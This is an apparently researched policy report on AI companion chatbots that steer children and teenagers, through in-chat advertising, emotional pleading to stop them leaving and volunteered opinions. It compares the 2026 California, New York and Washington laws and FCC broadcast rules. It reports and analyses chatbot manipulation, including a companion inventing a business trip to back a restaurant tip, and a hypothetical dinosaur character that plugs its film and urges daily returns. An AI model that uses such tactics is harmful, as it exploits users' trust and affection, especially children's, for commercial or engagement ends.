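Users may not recognize a recommendation as advertising when a chatbot includes it in a reply. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment designed to measure separately whether people notice such steering and whether they follow it. Participants did two tasks with a chatbot, one of which was planning a trip over 15 turns. Each task included five planned attempts to steer them. Two of the ten attempts favored a brand, and the participant then had to choose between named alternatives. Picking the hotel the chatbot had favored, for example, counted as following the recommendation.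 Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

The two measures can easily give different results, as they did for the Dutch children who watched a YouTuber promote fish sticks. But letting people flag messages puts them on guard, so they will probably notice more than they would while planning a real trip.

Trip planning is also a poor stand-in for a conversation with a trusted character, because someone comparing hotels expects to weigh options and has no reason to worry about hurting the chatbot's feelings.

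One of Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggests how such a recommendation might feel. A woman who was lonely while traveling sent her companion a photo of where she was, and he recommended a very good Hunan restaurant nearby. She later found it and asked how he had known about it. He said he had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew he had made this up, but wrote that in that moment she no longer felt lonely. Nobody seems to have paid for the mention. If the restaurant had, the invented business trip would have been a false testimonial from someone she loved, at a moment when she was grateful for his company.

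### An advocate's account

The Center for Digital Democracy, one of the groups that complained about YouTube Kids, has studied how companies use such conversations commercially. Its June 2026 report, *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), surveyed nine companies and found that Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap and xAI were "confirmed or likely" to put advertising in AI chats, use the chats to target advertising elsewhere, or both. This category combines established practices with probable ones, and labeled ads in a chat with the use of private conversations to choose ads on other sites. The finding also doesn't mean that all seven companies advertise to minors.

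Kopp argues that advertising can be intrusive even when it is only contextual. In a magazine, contextual advertising means placing an ad for skin cream next to an article about skin, but in a chat the context may be what a 14-year-old has just confided about her face. The system can infer that she is insecure, use that to choose an ad and then discard the inference, so a privacy law written for stored records may not apply. A ban on profiling would therefore still allow much advertising that most parents would object to.

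Kopp's claim that these systems adapt their persuasive approach to each person's weaknesses is less well supported. She bases it partly on ordinary advertising tools, such as Meta's Advantage+, which choose who sees which advertisement. She argues that choosing the people most likely to respond amounts to assessing how easily they can be persuaded. That fairly describes what the tools could do, but it isn't evidence that a chatbot has learned a particular child's weaknesses and used them to sell to that child.

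### What developers allow minors

Meta has changed its rules for teenagers several times. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, public criticism led it to remove statements from its internal standards that had permitted romantic interactions with children. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) then described a limited group of characters for teenagers, focused on topics such as education, sports and hobbies, and promised that parents would be able to block these characters.

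In January 2026, before those controls were ready, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its characters worldwide. The pause covers users who give a teenager's birth date and those who say they are adults but whom Meta's software flags as suspected teenagers. Meta calls the pause temporary and is working on a new version of the characters. Teenagers can still use its general assistant, Meta AI.

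According to Meta's help page, parents who supervise an account can see up to ten topics their teenager asked Meta AI about in the past week, but not the messages or replies. In October 2026, Meta extended this kind of oversight to the separate Meta AI app, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). The topics are broad, so a question about an easy after-school snack appears as "Lifestyle".

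This protects teenagers' privacy, which matters more at 16 than at 6. But parents can learn almost nothing about steering from it, because a parent who sees "Lifestyle" can't tell whether the assistant suggested a recipe or a brand. The list is also based on what the teenager wrote, so a subject the assistant raised but the teenager didn't take up would probably not appear.

Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) reports that the company faced several lawsuits over child safety, including one by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself. The restriction removes most of a character's opportunities to steer young users, including by pleading with them not to leave. It only works if the company can identify those users, however, and teenagers who want open-ended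 chat have a reason to lie about their age.

OpenAI still lets teenagers chat but sets conditions. In 2025 it announced controls that would let parents link their accounts to their teenager's, adjust how the model behaves and turn off its memory. Turning off memory is the most relevant to steering, because a chatbot without saved details has less to bring up unasked. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the published rules for its models. These principles put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage offline relationships and support. When OpenAI announced its advertising test a month later, it said it would not show advertisements to users it knew or believed to be under 18.

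OpenAI's advertising rule is the closest of these to a broadcast limit, because it depends on who the audience is, not on whether a particular advertisement is manipulative. It would not necessarily cover an unpaid recommendation.

These are all company policies, although state laws now require some similar protections. A company can withdraw a policy quickly, and outsiders can rarely check whether it works. Saha and colleagues describe a 2025 test of software meant to catch risky conversations between young people and generative AI. The best system missed about one in three of those conversations. Meta's pause and Character.AI's restriction are easier to verify, because anyone can open an account with a teenager's birth date and see whether a character answers.

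### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC can demand the internal records that outside testers lack. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the company behind Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from engagement, and their answers could help show whether any of them rewarded a model for longer sessions.

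The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published any findings. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI that October, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* indicates that those subpoenas belong to a separate investigation.

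## What California, New York and Washington let a chatbot say unasked to a child

From 2027, California, New York and Washington will limit what a companion chatbot may say to anyone under 18. The New York and Washington laws take effect on January 1, and California's main requirements begin on July 1. All three states restrict emotional pressure, but only California has rules for advertising in the chat, and only New York restricts the chatbot's opinions.

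California's SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The governor signed it on September 10, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text. New York's governor signed A. 10379 on October 28. The bill changed several times before it passed, but the signed law keeps the clauses on opinions, emotional questions and memory from an intermediate version, the New York State Assembly's *A. 10379-B* (2026). Washington's law is House Bill 2225, and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) contains its terms.

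The laws target chatbots that can sustain a relationship over many conversations. In California, these may include general-purpose assistants. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples.

The table shows how each law would probably treat a character that does these things unasked. "Prohibited" includes cases where the company only has to take reasonable measures to prevent the behavior.

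| What the character does | California | New York | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings up something personal from last week | Off unless a parent allows memory | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Sends a notification asking the child to come and chat | Off unless a parent allows notifications | No specific limit | Prohibited if it offers companionship |
| Asks how she is feeling | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
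| Says it will be lonely without her | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Answers her goodbye with "one more thing" | Unclear | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Says she must buy something to stay friends | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Recommends a toy and labels it as an advertisement | Probably allowed | Allowed unless framed as its opinion | Allowed |
| Says which politician it likes | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |

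### Calling a child back

California relies mostly on default settings. On a child's account, the company must turn off notifications and the chatbot's use of earlier conversations. It must also limit each session to an hour and total chatting to two hours a day. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these defaults.

The notification rule became stricter as the bill progressed. In April, the bill would have blocked notifications only from midnight to 6 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). TechNet, an industry group, thought even that was too rigid for a law that also covers a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork. The final law turns notifications off at all hours by default.

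The rule on memory is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can reopen old conversations as long as the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The drafting is hard to follow, but the company can apparently also turn on lasting memory by default for this age group if it has effective safeguards. With a younger child, the dragon in the earlier example could ask about a loose tooth the next day only if a parent had allowed it to remember.

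In New York, the dragon could not ask at all, because a chatbot may not use information about a child's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" from an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The intermediate version had no exception for parents who wanted the chatbot to remember.

The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, called the twelve-hour limit arbitrary in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* and said it would impair accessibility features. The objection is reasonable, because a child who told a reading tutor on Monday that she was dyslexic might have to tell it again on Tuesday. California's definition of lasting memory avoids this problem by excluding information needed for user preferences, including educational settings.

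Washington requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause a chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The law doesn't limit memory or notifications in themselves, but four of its eight examples of these techniques concern keeping users or bringing them back. A chatbot may not prompt a minor to return for emotional support or companionship, or use excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use. It may not pretend to feel distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when she wants to leave, cut back or delete her account. It also may not make statements "designed to discourage taking breaks" or suggest that she needs to return frequently.

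The other four are mimicking romance, promoting isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot, encouraging secrecy from parents, and asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them. Because these are only examples, Washington could also act against an unlisted technique that prolongs an emotional relationship.

California has nearly the same clause on breaks but leaves out the word "designed", so it is better suited to habits that nobody designed and the model picked up in training, such as delaying goodbyes. In Washington, the company could argue that nobody intended the statement to discourage a break, while in California, officials would only have to show that the chatbot discouraged one and that the company hadn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

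Most of the pleading that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps would be hard to defend under any of the three laws. The reply that kept adults longest, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", is harder to judge because it expresses no sadness and doesn't suggest that the user owes the character anything. California and Washington could treat it as discouraging a break, but a company would answer that finishing a thought is ordinary conversation. None of the three laws requires the character to say goodbye when the user does.

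A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar point about the state's bill in April. The Chamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless lawmakers made changes, arguing that the clause on breaks didn't distinguish harmful conduct from good-faith interactions. For example, a math tutor that suggests finishing the last problem before stopping is discouraging a break. The final law has no exception for this, so companies will have to rely on officials' common sense.

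### Whether a character may voice an advertisement

California prohibits companies from showing a child advertisements based on her activity on other companies' services, or using her personal information to target advertising in a chat. But it allows "age-appropriate contextual advertising" during a session. The company can choose these advertisements using her age, approximate location, device and anything in the session that relates to her "expressed interest in goods or services". It may not use that information to profile her, and it must clearly and conspicuously label every advertisement it displays.

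A separate clause requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot itself from "facilitating advertising during chat conversation" that breaks the rules above.

The most natural reading is that a character may deliver a labeled contextual advertisement. If lawmakers had wanted to keep all advertising out of the conversation, they would have had no reason to limit the clause to advertising that breaks the rules.

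The bill's history supports this reading. The version that the Assembly committee analyzed on July 1 still required companies to prevent product advertising during chats, labeled or not. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists two later amendments, on August 17 and August 28, so one of them must have added the exception for compliant advertising. The August changes also removed a reference to product placement in chats.

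The best argument against this reading is the word "display", which describes a box on a screen better than something a character says. A court could decide that the law permits only the box. But the clause on the chatbot's output refers to advertising "during chat conversation", which is an odd way to describe something beside the conversation. A company could also point out that a character's written messages also appear on a screen.

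Even if a character may deliver the advertisement, other clauses limit how it can sell. It may not claim to feel emotion, so "I love this doll" would be risky. It also may not claim a special understanding of the child, which would rule out "I know you better than anyone, and you need this doll". It could probably still announce an advertisement and tell the child that the doll she mentioned is on sale, in the same voice that just told her a bedtime story.

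The Senate Judiciary Committee had given a good reason for the original ban, which was that advertisements in a conversation are more likely to feel like recommendations from a friend. It asked readers to imagine learning that their best friend had been paid to suggest a restaurant. A label tells the child about the payment, but the recommendation still comes from a friend. In the Dutch experiment with the YouTuber Enzo Knol, labels did little to change the opinions of children who had a strong bond with him.

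The sponsors described the advertising rules differently as the bill changed. In April, the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) listed "prohibitions on advertising" among the bill's provisions. When the bill passed, *A Victory for Children*, a statement from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, instead listed "strict limitations on targeted advertising". In it, Wicks said the sponsors had negotiated with stakeholders for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards". The statement didn't explain why the bill no longer included a general ban on advertising in chats.

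The change weakened the bill's proposed ban on advertising to children, which was partly why the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy had backed the bill. The group had warned that companies could turn private conversations into "a powerful mechanism for manipulation".

The final law addresses part of this concern. In Kopp's example, a 14-year-old confides in a chatbot about her skin. She has expressed unhappiness but no interest in a product, so California probably wouldn't let the company use what she said to choose an advertisement. If she asks about face wash, the company can use that question to choose one during the session.

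The law doesn't define advertising, which leaves some uncertainty about unpaid plugs. A company that promotes its own dolls is advertising in the ordinary sense, even though nobody pays it to. It is less clear whether the word would cover the doll Cayla's praise of Disney films, since Disney may not have paid for it.

### Recommendations the child asks for

California's clause on advertising in the conversation exempts products and services that the user has explicitly asked the chatbot to recommend. Without the exemption, a chatbot that answered "Which bike is best for a ten-year-old?" by naming a bike might seem to be advertising it. The company would then have to label honest advice as an advertisement or withhold it.

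A child who asks what to buy for a friend's birthday has clearly requested a product recommendation, unlike one who only says she is bored. If she asks "What can we play?", she has requested an activity, so the exception probably shouldn't cover an answer that names a game she would have to buy.

The exception is easiest to abuse when the character prompts the request. The dragon could ask, "Do you want to know which toy all the dragons like?" Almost any six-year-old would say yes, and the company could then argue that she had explicitly requested the recommendation. The robot Miko 3's on-screen suggestions, worded as the child's own requests, raise the same problem. The law doesn't require the child to bring up the subject first, but unless enforcers do, the exception won't distinguish requested recommendations from unrequested ones.

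The exception also applies only to the clause on the chatbot's output, not to the separate duty to label every advertisement displayed to a child, so it mainly protects unpaid advice. If a bicycle company pays to have its bike recommended, the answer probably still needs a label even though the child asked for it.

California lets a chatbot make recommendations that a child hasn't asked for, and its main requirement is that they be labeled. The company may match an advertisement to an interest the child has mentioned. If she hasn't mentioned any, it may still choose an advertisement based on her age, approximate location and device.

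Washington and New York have no general rule on advertising in chats. Washington's clause on purchases, which California nearly copies, covers only purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship. Under that clause, a character may not tell a child that it will stop being her friend unless she buys it a hat, but it may mention that the shop has new hats. In New York, the character may not say that it would love a hat, because that is an emotional appeal, but it seems to be allowed to say simply that hats are on sale.

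### Opinions and feelings in New York

New York's intermediate version prohibited "prompted or unprompted outputs framed as the advanced chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals". Such a clause applies whether or not the child asked. A character would break it by volunteering the name of its favorite politician, or by naming its favorite color when asked.

The clause on emotions is narrower. It covers "unprompted or unsolicited" questions or remarks about the child's feelings that go beyond a direct response to what she wrote. A chatbot can therefore respond to a child who says everyone hates her, but it can't open the conversation by asking whether she is sad. Another clause prohibits the chatbot from stating or implying that it is an authority figure or has a personal or professional relationship with her.

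Of the three laws, only New York's directly addresses steering toward opinions. Its practical advantage is that an inspector can apply it without deciding whether an opinion is harmful or whether anyone at the company wanted to spread it. NBC News found a toy repeating Chinese Communist Party positions but couldn't show who had chosen them. If a companion app did the same in the first person, New York could enforce its law without establishing who chose the positions.

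The word "framed" is a serious weakness. The character must not say "I think the mayor is doing a great job," but "The mayor is doing a great job" isn't obviously framed as a personal opinion. A company could comply by having its character state opinions as facts, which might be worse for the child. Most of the four-year-olds in Danovitch and Mills's second experiment rejected a favorite character's odd opinions, but children may find it harder to disagree with a claim presented as general knowledge.

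The Business Council objected that the opinion clause would prohibit an AI tutor from saying, "I think you did a great job on that answer." It also said that mental health tools could not ask, "How are you feeling?" The wording seems to support both objections, and the second matters more because a child in trouble may not raise the subject herself. The Council also claimed that the clause on emotions would cover "How can I help you today?", but this is less convincing because that question isn't about feelings.

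The Council was criticizing an early version, and lawmakers later removed some of what it disliked. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as introduced in January, would have banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and would have let injured people sue for punitive damages. The intermediate version had neither provision.

The Council had also complained that the bill covered every chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including homework tools and shopping assistants. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes the signed law as one on "unsafe AI companion features", which suggests that lawmakers narrowed the range of chatbots covered too. But the objections about opinions and feelings still apply to companion chatbots that also teach or offer support.

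The law's vagueness has also drawn criticism from outside industry. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

The sponsors answer that weaker rules have left children exposed. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez said the law puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children". Governor Kathy Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends. When Gonzalez introduced the bill, Attorney General Letitia James cited "overwhelming evidence" that children were encountering dangerous content, according to Gonzalez's office in *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez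 Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. These are good reasons to act, but they don't resolve the tutor example. The intermediate version of the bill let the attorney general issue regulations, which would be one way to settle such cases.

Despite the criticism, the Assembly passed the bill unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

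Some advocates in California wanted the same approach. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective said they would support SB 1119 if it adopted parts of New York's bill, and a teachers' union asked for a ban on simulating friendship or affection. Lawmakers didn't go that far, but between July and the final vote they added clauses barring a chatbot from claiming to be capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support. In the same weeks, they made the bill more permissive about advertising.

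California already had reason to avoid a broad ban because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior. Newsom said the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban and that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. SB 1119 came out of meetings held in response to the veto. A year after the veto, he signed a ban on chatbot toys for children under 16, so California's rules on what a character may say to younger children will mainly matter for apps.

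The laws also require some unprompted messages. Washington requires a chatbot to start a minor's conversation with a reminder that it isn't human, and to repeat the reminder at least every hour. California requires similar notices, reminders about usage, and referrals to a crisis service when a child is at risk of suicide. It also lets chatbots give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

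### The exemption for bots that only sell

New York exempts chatbots that companies offer solely for customer service, account information or information about their products. The January version put no conditions on this exemption. The intermediate version required that the bot's outputs be "limited to direct responses to user prompts" and that it be unable to respond on other topics. The signed law keeps only the second condition.

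The condition that lawmakers dropped would have separated requested from unrequested selling more clearly than anything in the three laws. To qualify for the exemption, a shop's chatbot would have had to wait for a question about a doll before talking about one. Under the signed law, it can greet a child with an offer and still qualify.

The exemption also appears to free such a bot from the rules on opinions and emotional appeals. New York bars a dragon that tells bedtime stories from telling a child that it loves the new doll, but may allow a dragon that can discuss only the shop's products to say so. A company could use the same name, voice and picture for both, so a child fond of the storyteller would meet what looked like the same friend in the shop.

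A regulator could respond that a character borrowed from a companion app isn't there solely to provide information about products. That would be sensible, but the company would also have a fair argument, because the exemption depends on the bot's purpose, not on which character it resembles.

California also leaves bots used only for customer service out of its definition of a companion chatbot. Washington's exemption is narrower and applies only if the bot doesn't sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and produce outputs likely to provoke an emotional response. A shop's dragon chatbot that remembered a child and told her it had missed her would probably not be exempt.

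### Who can enforce the rules

In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over violations of the rules on default settings and the chatbot's output, but only if the child suffered actual harm. If the harm is financial, it must exceed $1,000 per child. A parent whose daughter spent $40 on a doll after an unlabeled sales pitch from a chatbot could complain to the attorney general but couldn't sue under this law.

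New York's attorney general enforces its law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation and court orders, including orders to delete unlawfully obtained data. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under its consumer protection law.

The Hot Wheels stations were liable for commercials that aired by mistake, but California and Washington mostly require "reasonable measures" to prevent prohibited outputs. This is sensible for language models, which can produce a bad reply despite good safeguards. But one transcript may not be enough to prove a violation, because an official would need to know how often the chatbot said such things and what the company had done about it. California's duty to label advertisements is stricter, because it applies whether or not the company took precautions.

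California's audits could supply some of the missing evidence. From 2029, companies must have an outside auditor check their compliance every two years and must give the auditor the necessary documents. An auditor could learn, for example, that a company had rewarded its model for longer conversations, which a tester would struggle to establish. Companies must publish a short summary of each audit. The full report stays confidential, though the attorney general can obtain it for cause.

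Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, so many smaller products will go unaudited until then. The exemption partly addresses an objection from the American Innovators Network, an industry group, which said audits would impose disproportionate costs on startups. But a small company can make a manipulative companion as easily as a large one, and parents are less likely to have heard of its problems.

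All of these rules depend on knowing who is a child. California will rely mainly on an age signal from the user's device, which parents can set up. A company that doesn't determine a user's age must apply the children's protections to everyone. Washington's rules for minors apply if the company knows the user is a minor or if the chatbot is aimed at minors. In New York, companies must check ages and offer at least one method that doesn't require government identification.

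### Other states and federal law

LaCasse counted 12 states, including California and New York, that had passed a chatbot safety law by July 2026. The requirements vary, and many of the earlier rules dealt mainly with disclosure and suicide prevention. Gluck told Levy that the newer California and New York laws could be models for other states when their legislatures meet in 2027.

Congress could override these laws with a federal one, setting either a minimum that states may exceed or a single national standard that replaces their rules. Levy reported in October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Donald Trump had warned states not to do so. His warning doesn't cancel state laws, but the federal government can challenge them in court, and a court can strike down a law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 1119 provides that it doesn't require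 any company to violate federal law, and if a court rejects one of its provisions, the rest can stay in force.

A national law on chatbots might not end states' cases against AI companies. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their general consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Those laws don't mention chatbots, and Congress could leave them in force even if it replaced the states' AI rules. But a lawsuit under a general ban on deception would take longer to establish whether a character may recommend a doll.

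An older California law shows how a constitutional challenge might go. The state's Age-Appropriate Design Code covers online services that children are likely to use. Courts have blocked parts of it, partly for vagueness, but in 2026 a federal appeals court refused to strike down the whole law as an unconstitutional restriction on content.

The Senate Judiciary Committee thought SB 1119's advertising rules would avoid the vagueness problem because they were clear prohibitions that didn't require judging what might harm a child. That argument was stronger for the flat ban than it is for the final law, which also requires officials to decide whether an advertisement is "age-appropriate". The clause against praise that is "disproportionate to the context" looks more vulnerable, because a company can tell whether it has labeled an advertisement but can't be sure how much praise a court would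 consider proportionate for a seven-year-old's drawing.

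## How the broadcast rules would apply to a conversation

Unlike the state laws of 2026, which were written for chatbots, the broadcast rules were written for programs that anyone can record. But in 2004, as digital television made it possible for children to click links on the screen, the FCC considered whether to regulate such links. It decided that doing so would be premature because hardly any programs used them, but it warned broadcasters not to use interactive technology to get around the limits on advertising.

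The FCC tentatively concluded that it should prohibit interactive features that connect children to commercial matter during their programs, unless parents opt in. Five years later its chairman, Julius Genachowski, told senators that he was inclined to affirm this, according to TV Technology's *Children's TV inquiry in; interactive kids' DTV ads out, says chairman*. The FCC had still not adopted a rule when Inside Privacy's *Comcast/NBCU Commit to Limit Interactive Advertising in Children's Programming* described the two companies' promises to limit such advertising. The practices listed in that article include polls that promote a product or collect information about viewers' commercial preferences. An AI character conducts this kind of poll when it asks a child which of three toys she likes best.

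### Rules that depend on a script, a break and a license

Each of the four main broadcast devices relies on some feature of television that a conversation lacks.

| Broadcast device | What it relies on | Closest substitute in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Separating programs from advertising | A fixed program that stops for a break | A pause, an announcement and a different voice |
| No selling by the host | A schedule, so the host can sell at other times | No selling by the character at any time |
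| Hourly limit on advertising | Advertising sold by the minute | A limit on the number of pitches |
| Counting a whole program as advertising | A program with a definite start and end | Counting a whole session or day |

A company could build a break into a conversation by having the character stop talking while an adult voice announces and reads an advertisement. Unlike a television character, an AI character can answer a child who then asks whether the toy is any good, and its answer becomes part of the sales pitch. A separation rule for conversations would need to cover what the character says about an advertisement afterward. It could require the character to say only that this was an advertisement and that a parent can help the child decide.

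The ban on host-selling becomes much broader in a conversation. On television, a character can still sell during the rest of the schedule, outside its own show. An AI character is available whenever the child opens the app, so all the time she spends with it counts as "during the show". Applied literally, the rule would stop the character from ever selling to a child who talks with it. The FCC's reasoning in *Broadcast Services; Children's Television; Cable Operators* (2006) supports that result. The agency said that children's trust in characters lets advertisers "take unfair advantage of the relationship", whether the selling happens on the air or on a website.

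The hourly limit is almost useless in a conversation. A spoken recommendation takes about five seconds, so the weekend allowance of 10.5 minutes an hour would permit 126 of them. A limit on the number of recommendations would make more sense, but someone would have to decide whether three sentences about the same doll count as one recommendation or three.

Counting the whole program as advertising is a far stronger rule, and the FCC applies it to indirect promotion too, such as a commercial for an unrelated cereal with a toy from the show in the box. The rule is hard to apply to a conversation because it is unclear what the "program" is. If it is a session, a company could end the session after ten minutes and start another, so that a single pitch would make only ten minutes of talk count as advertising. Treating the child's whole day as the program would prevent this.

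All four devices also rely on a licensed station. The station needs the FCC to renew its license, must certify that it followed the rules and can't blame its suppliers for violations. In 2006 the FCC refused to let broadcasters rely on program providers' assurances that a website met the FCC's tests. An AI toy may involve a toymaker, an app developer and a separate company that supplies the model, and none of them needs a license. The state laws make the operator responsible, which is sensible because the operator writes the instructions and chooses the model.

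Nothing fully replaces the public recording of a broadcast. Inspectors can talk to the character through a test account, but that doesn't show what the character said to a particular child. They could require companies to keep transcripts, but these would also preserve everything the child confided. A log of only the character's unprompted lines would be a reasonable compromise, though even those lines can reveal something about the child.

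Licensing doesn't make enforcement secure, either. According to *Children's Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters*, the FCC's commissioners confirmed the *Team Hot Wheels* fines by only three to two, and two recent Supreme Court decisions could affect similar future cases.

### An hour with an invented dinosaur

In this invented example, a seven-year-old opens an app on a Saturday morning and talks for an hour with Tully, a dinosaur whose lines come from a language model. The company behind the app also makes Tully's films.

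While they are talking about volcanoes, Tully says, "There's a huge one in my new film! It opens on Friday." A little later, it says they could go inside the volcano with the paid version, and she could ask her dad about it. Then, without being asked, it says, "I think the government should stop people drilling for oil." It suggests reading a library book about a girl who finds a fossil. When the hour is nearly up, it says, "Come back tomorrow and I'll tell you what hatched from the egg."

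| What Tully does | FCC rules, by analogy | Adam's Law | New York's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions its new film | Probably host-selling | Probably needs an advertising label | Probably allowed |
| Suggests a paid upgrade | Host-selling | Probably needs an advertising label | Probably allowed |
| Gives an opinion on oil drilling | Not covered | Not covered | Prohibited |
| Proposes a library book | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
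| Asks her to come back tomorrow | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed |

The company could argue that the mention of the film isn't advertising because nobody paid for it, and the FCC defines commercial matter as air time that someone has bought. But the agency has interpreted that definition broadly. In 2004 it decided that a station's promotions for its own programs could count, because larger audiences let the station charge more for advertising. A company that promotes its own film benefits even more directly. The FCC has also said that a host who tells children to race to the toy store turns the program into commercial matter. Tully is less pushy, but the opening date has nothing to do with volcanoes and is useful mainly to someone planning to see the film.

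The upgrade is easier to judge, because Tully is asking the child to get a parent to pay. Under Adam's Law, a label would probably be enough, since Tully doesn't say that their friendship depends on the purchase. In New York, the pitch is probably legal as long as Tully doesn't turn it into an emotional appeal.

New York's law does cover the app. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that the signed version applies to systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", not only to products marketed as companions. As introduced, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibited a chatbot from suggesting that it was a fictional character, which would have ruled out Tully. The signed law allows Tully to be a dinosaur character but prohibits it from suggesting that it is alive.

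The remark about oil drilling falls outside the FCC's children's advertising rules because it doesn't sell a product. If an advocacy group had paid for it, separate broadcast rules would require a station to name the sponsor, but the child would still hear the opinion. New York prohibits the remark because Tully says "I think", and the company would have a better defense if Tully had left out those two words.

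The library book is the least troublesome suggestion, provided the company gains nothing from it. The FCC made a similar distinction when it exempted public service announcements for independent nonprofits or government bodies from its website rules, as long as the station doesn't control the website they mention. If Tully's company sold the fossil book, the suggestion would look much more like the film plug. If Tully chose the book because the child had mentioned fossils last week, New York would probably bar Tully from using that remark, and California would require a parent to have turned memory on.

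Television characters have always been free to ask children to come back. The FCC tightened its treatment of program promotions in 2004, but two years later it exempted promotions for children's programs on the same channel. Adam's Law requires companies to prevent suggestions that a child "needs to return frequently". A single invitation to come back tomorrow probably doesn't amount to that. But if Tully ends every session with a new egg, the child hears a daily reason to return, and an official who reads only one transcript would miss the pattern. New York's prohibition on features that optimize engagement wouldn't cover the egg story, because it applies only when the optimization overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.

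Whether Tully stays within the time limit depends on how advertising is counted. Tully's two sales pitches take perhaps 15 seconds, about 2% of the 10.5 minutes allowed in a weekend hour. But if the film plug makes the whole session count as advertising, the total is 60 minutes, more than five times the limit. Even a one-second plug would have this effect, so the company would have to remove it or keep the child's conversation with Tully under 10.5 minutes in that hour.

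Penalties would also add up quickly. The FCC originally proposed $4,000 for each half-hour showing of *Team Hot Wheels*, which could reach thousands of children at once, while an hour with Tully reaches only one. At the same rate, promoting the film to 100,000 children in separate hour-long sessions would bring a penalty of $800 million. California's maximum for a negligent violation, $5,000 per affected child, would come to $500 million. A regulator would be unlikely to demand either sum, but penalties designed for broadcasts would need adjusting before anyone applied them to private conversations.

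### What makes steering manipulative

These rules judge Tully by whether something is for sale and how Tully words a sentence. Philosophers have asked more directly what makes influencing someone wrong. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. Unlike manipulation, persuasion openly gives a person reasons to consider. Coercion is also open, but it leaves her no acceptable alternative. The philosophers' main concern is autonomy, since a manipulated person acts on reasons that aren't really her own. They argue that digital technology makes manipulation easier because companies can learn people's weaknesses and adapt what each person sees.

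The film plug fits this definition well. The child thinks she is hearing about volcanoes, and the plug works partly because she likes Tully. An advertising label makes the influence less hidden only if she understands it, and even then the company can still exploit her affection. That exploitation explains what is wrong with host-selling better than confusion alone does, because it also applies to a child who recognizes the advertisement.

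Open pleading fits less easily, because if Tully cried when the child tried to leave, she would know what it wanted. Other philosophers, including Robert Noggle, argue that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator thinks they should be. A company that makes a child feel guilty about closing an app, when it knows she has done nothing wrong, is therefore manipulating her even though she can see the tears. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could reply that something is still hidden, because the child doesn't know that a company chose the tears to keep her playing. The pleading counts as manipulation on either account, but Noggle's doesn't depend on what a seven-year-old knows about product design.

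The book suggestion is harder for both accounts than it first appears. Tully may be using the child's affection to get her to read, and the child may not know that her mother set this goal. Adults often influence children this way, and parents have a legitimate role in guiding a seven-year-old who is still learning to make her own decisions. Having a popular character doesn't give a company the same role, which is a reason to let parents see and choose what the character encourages.

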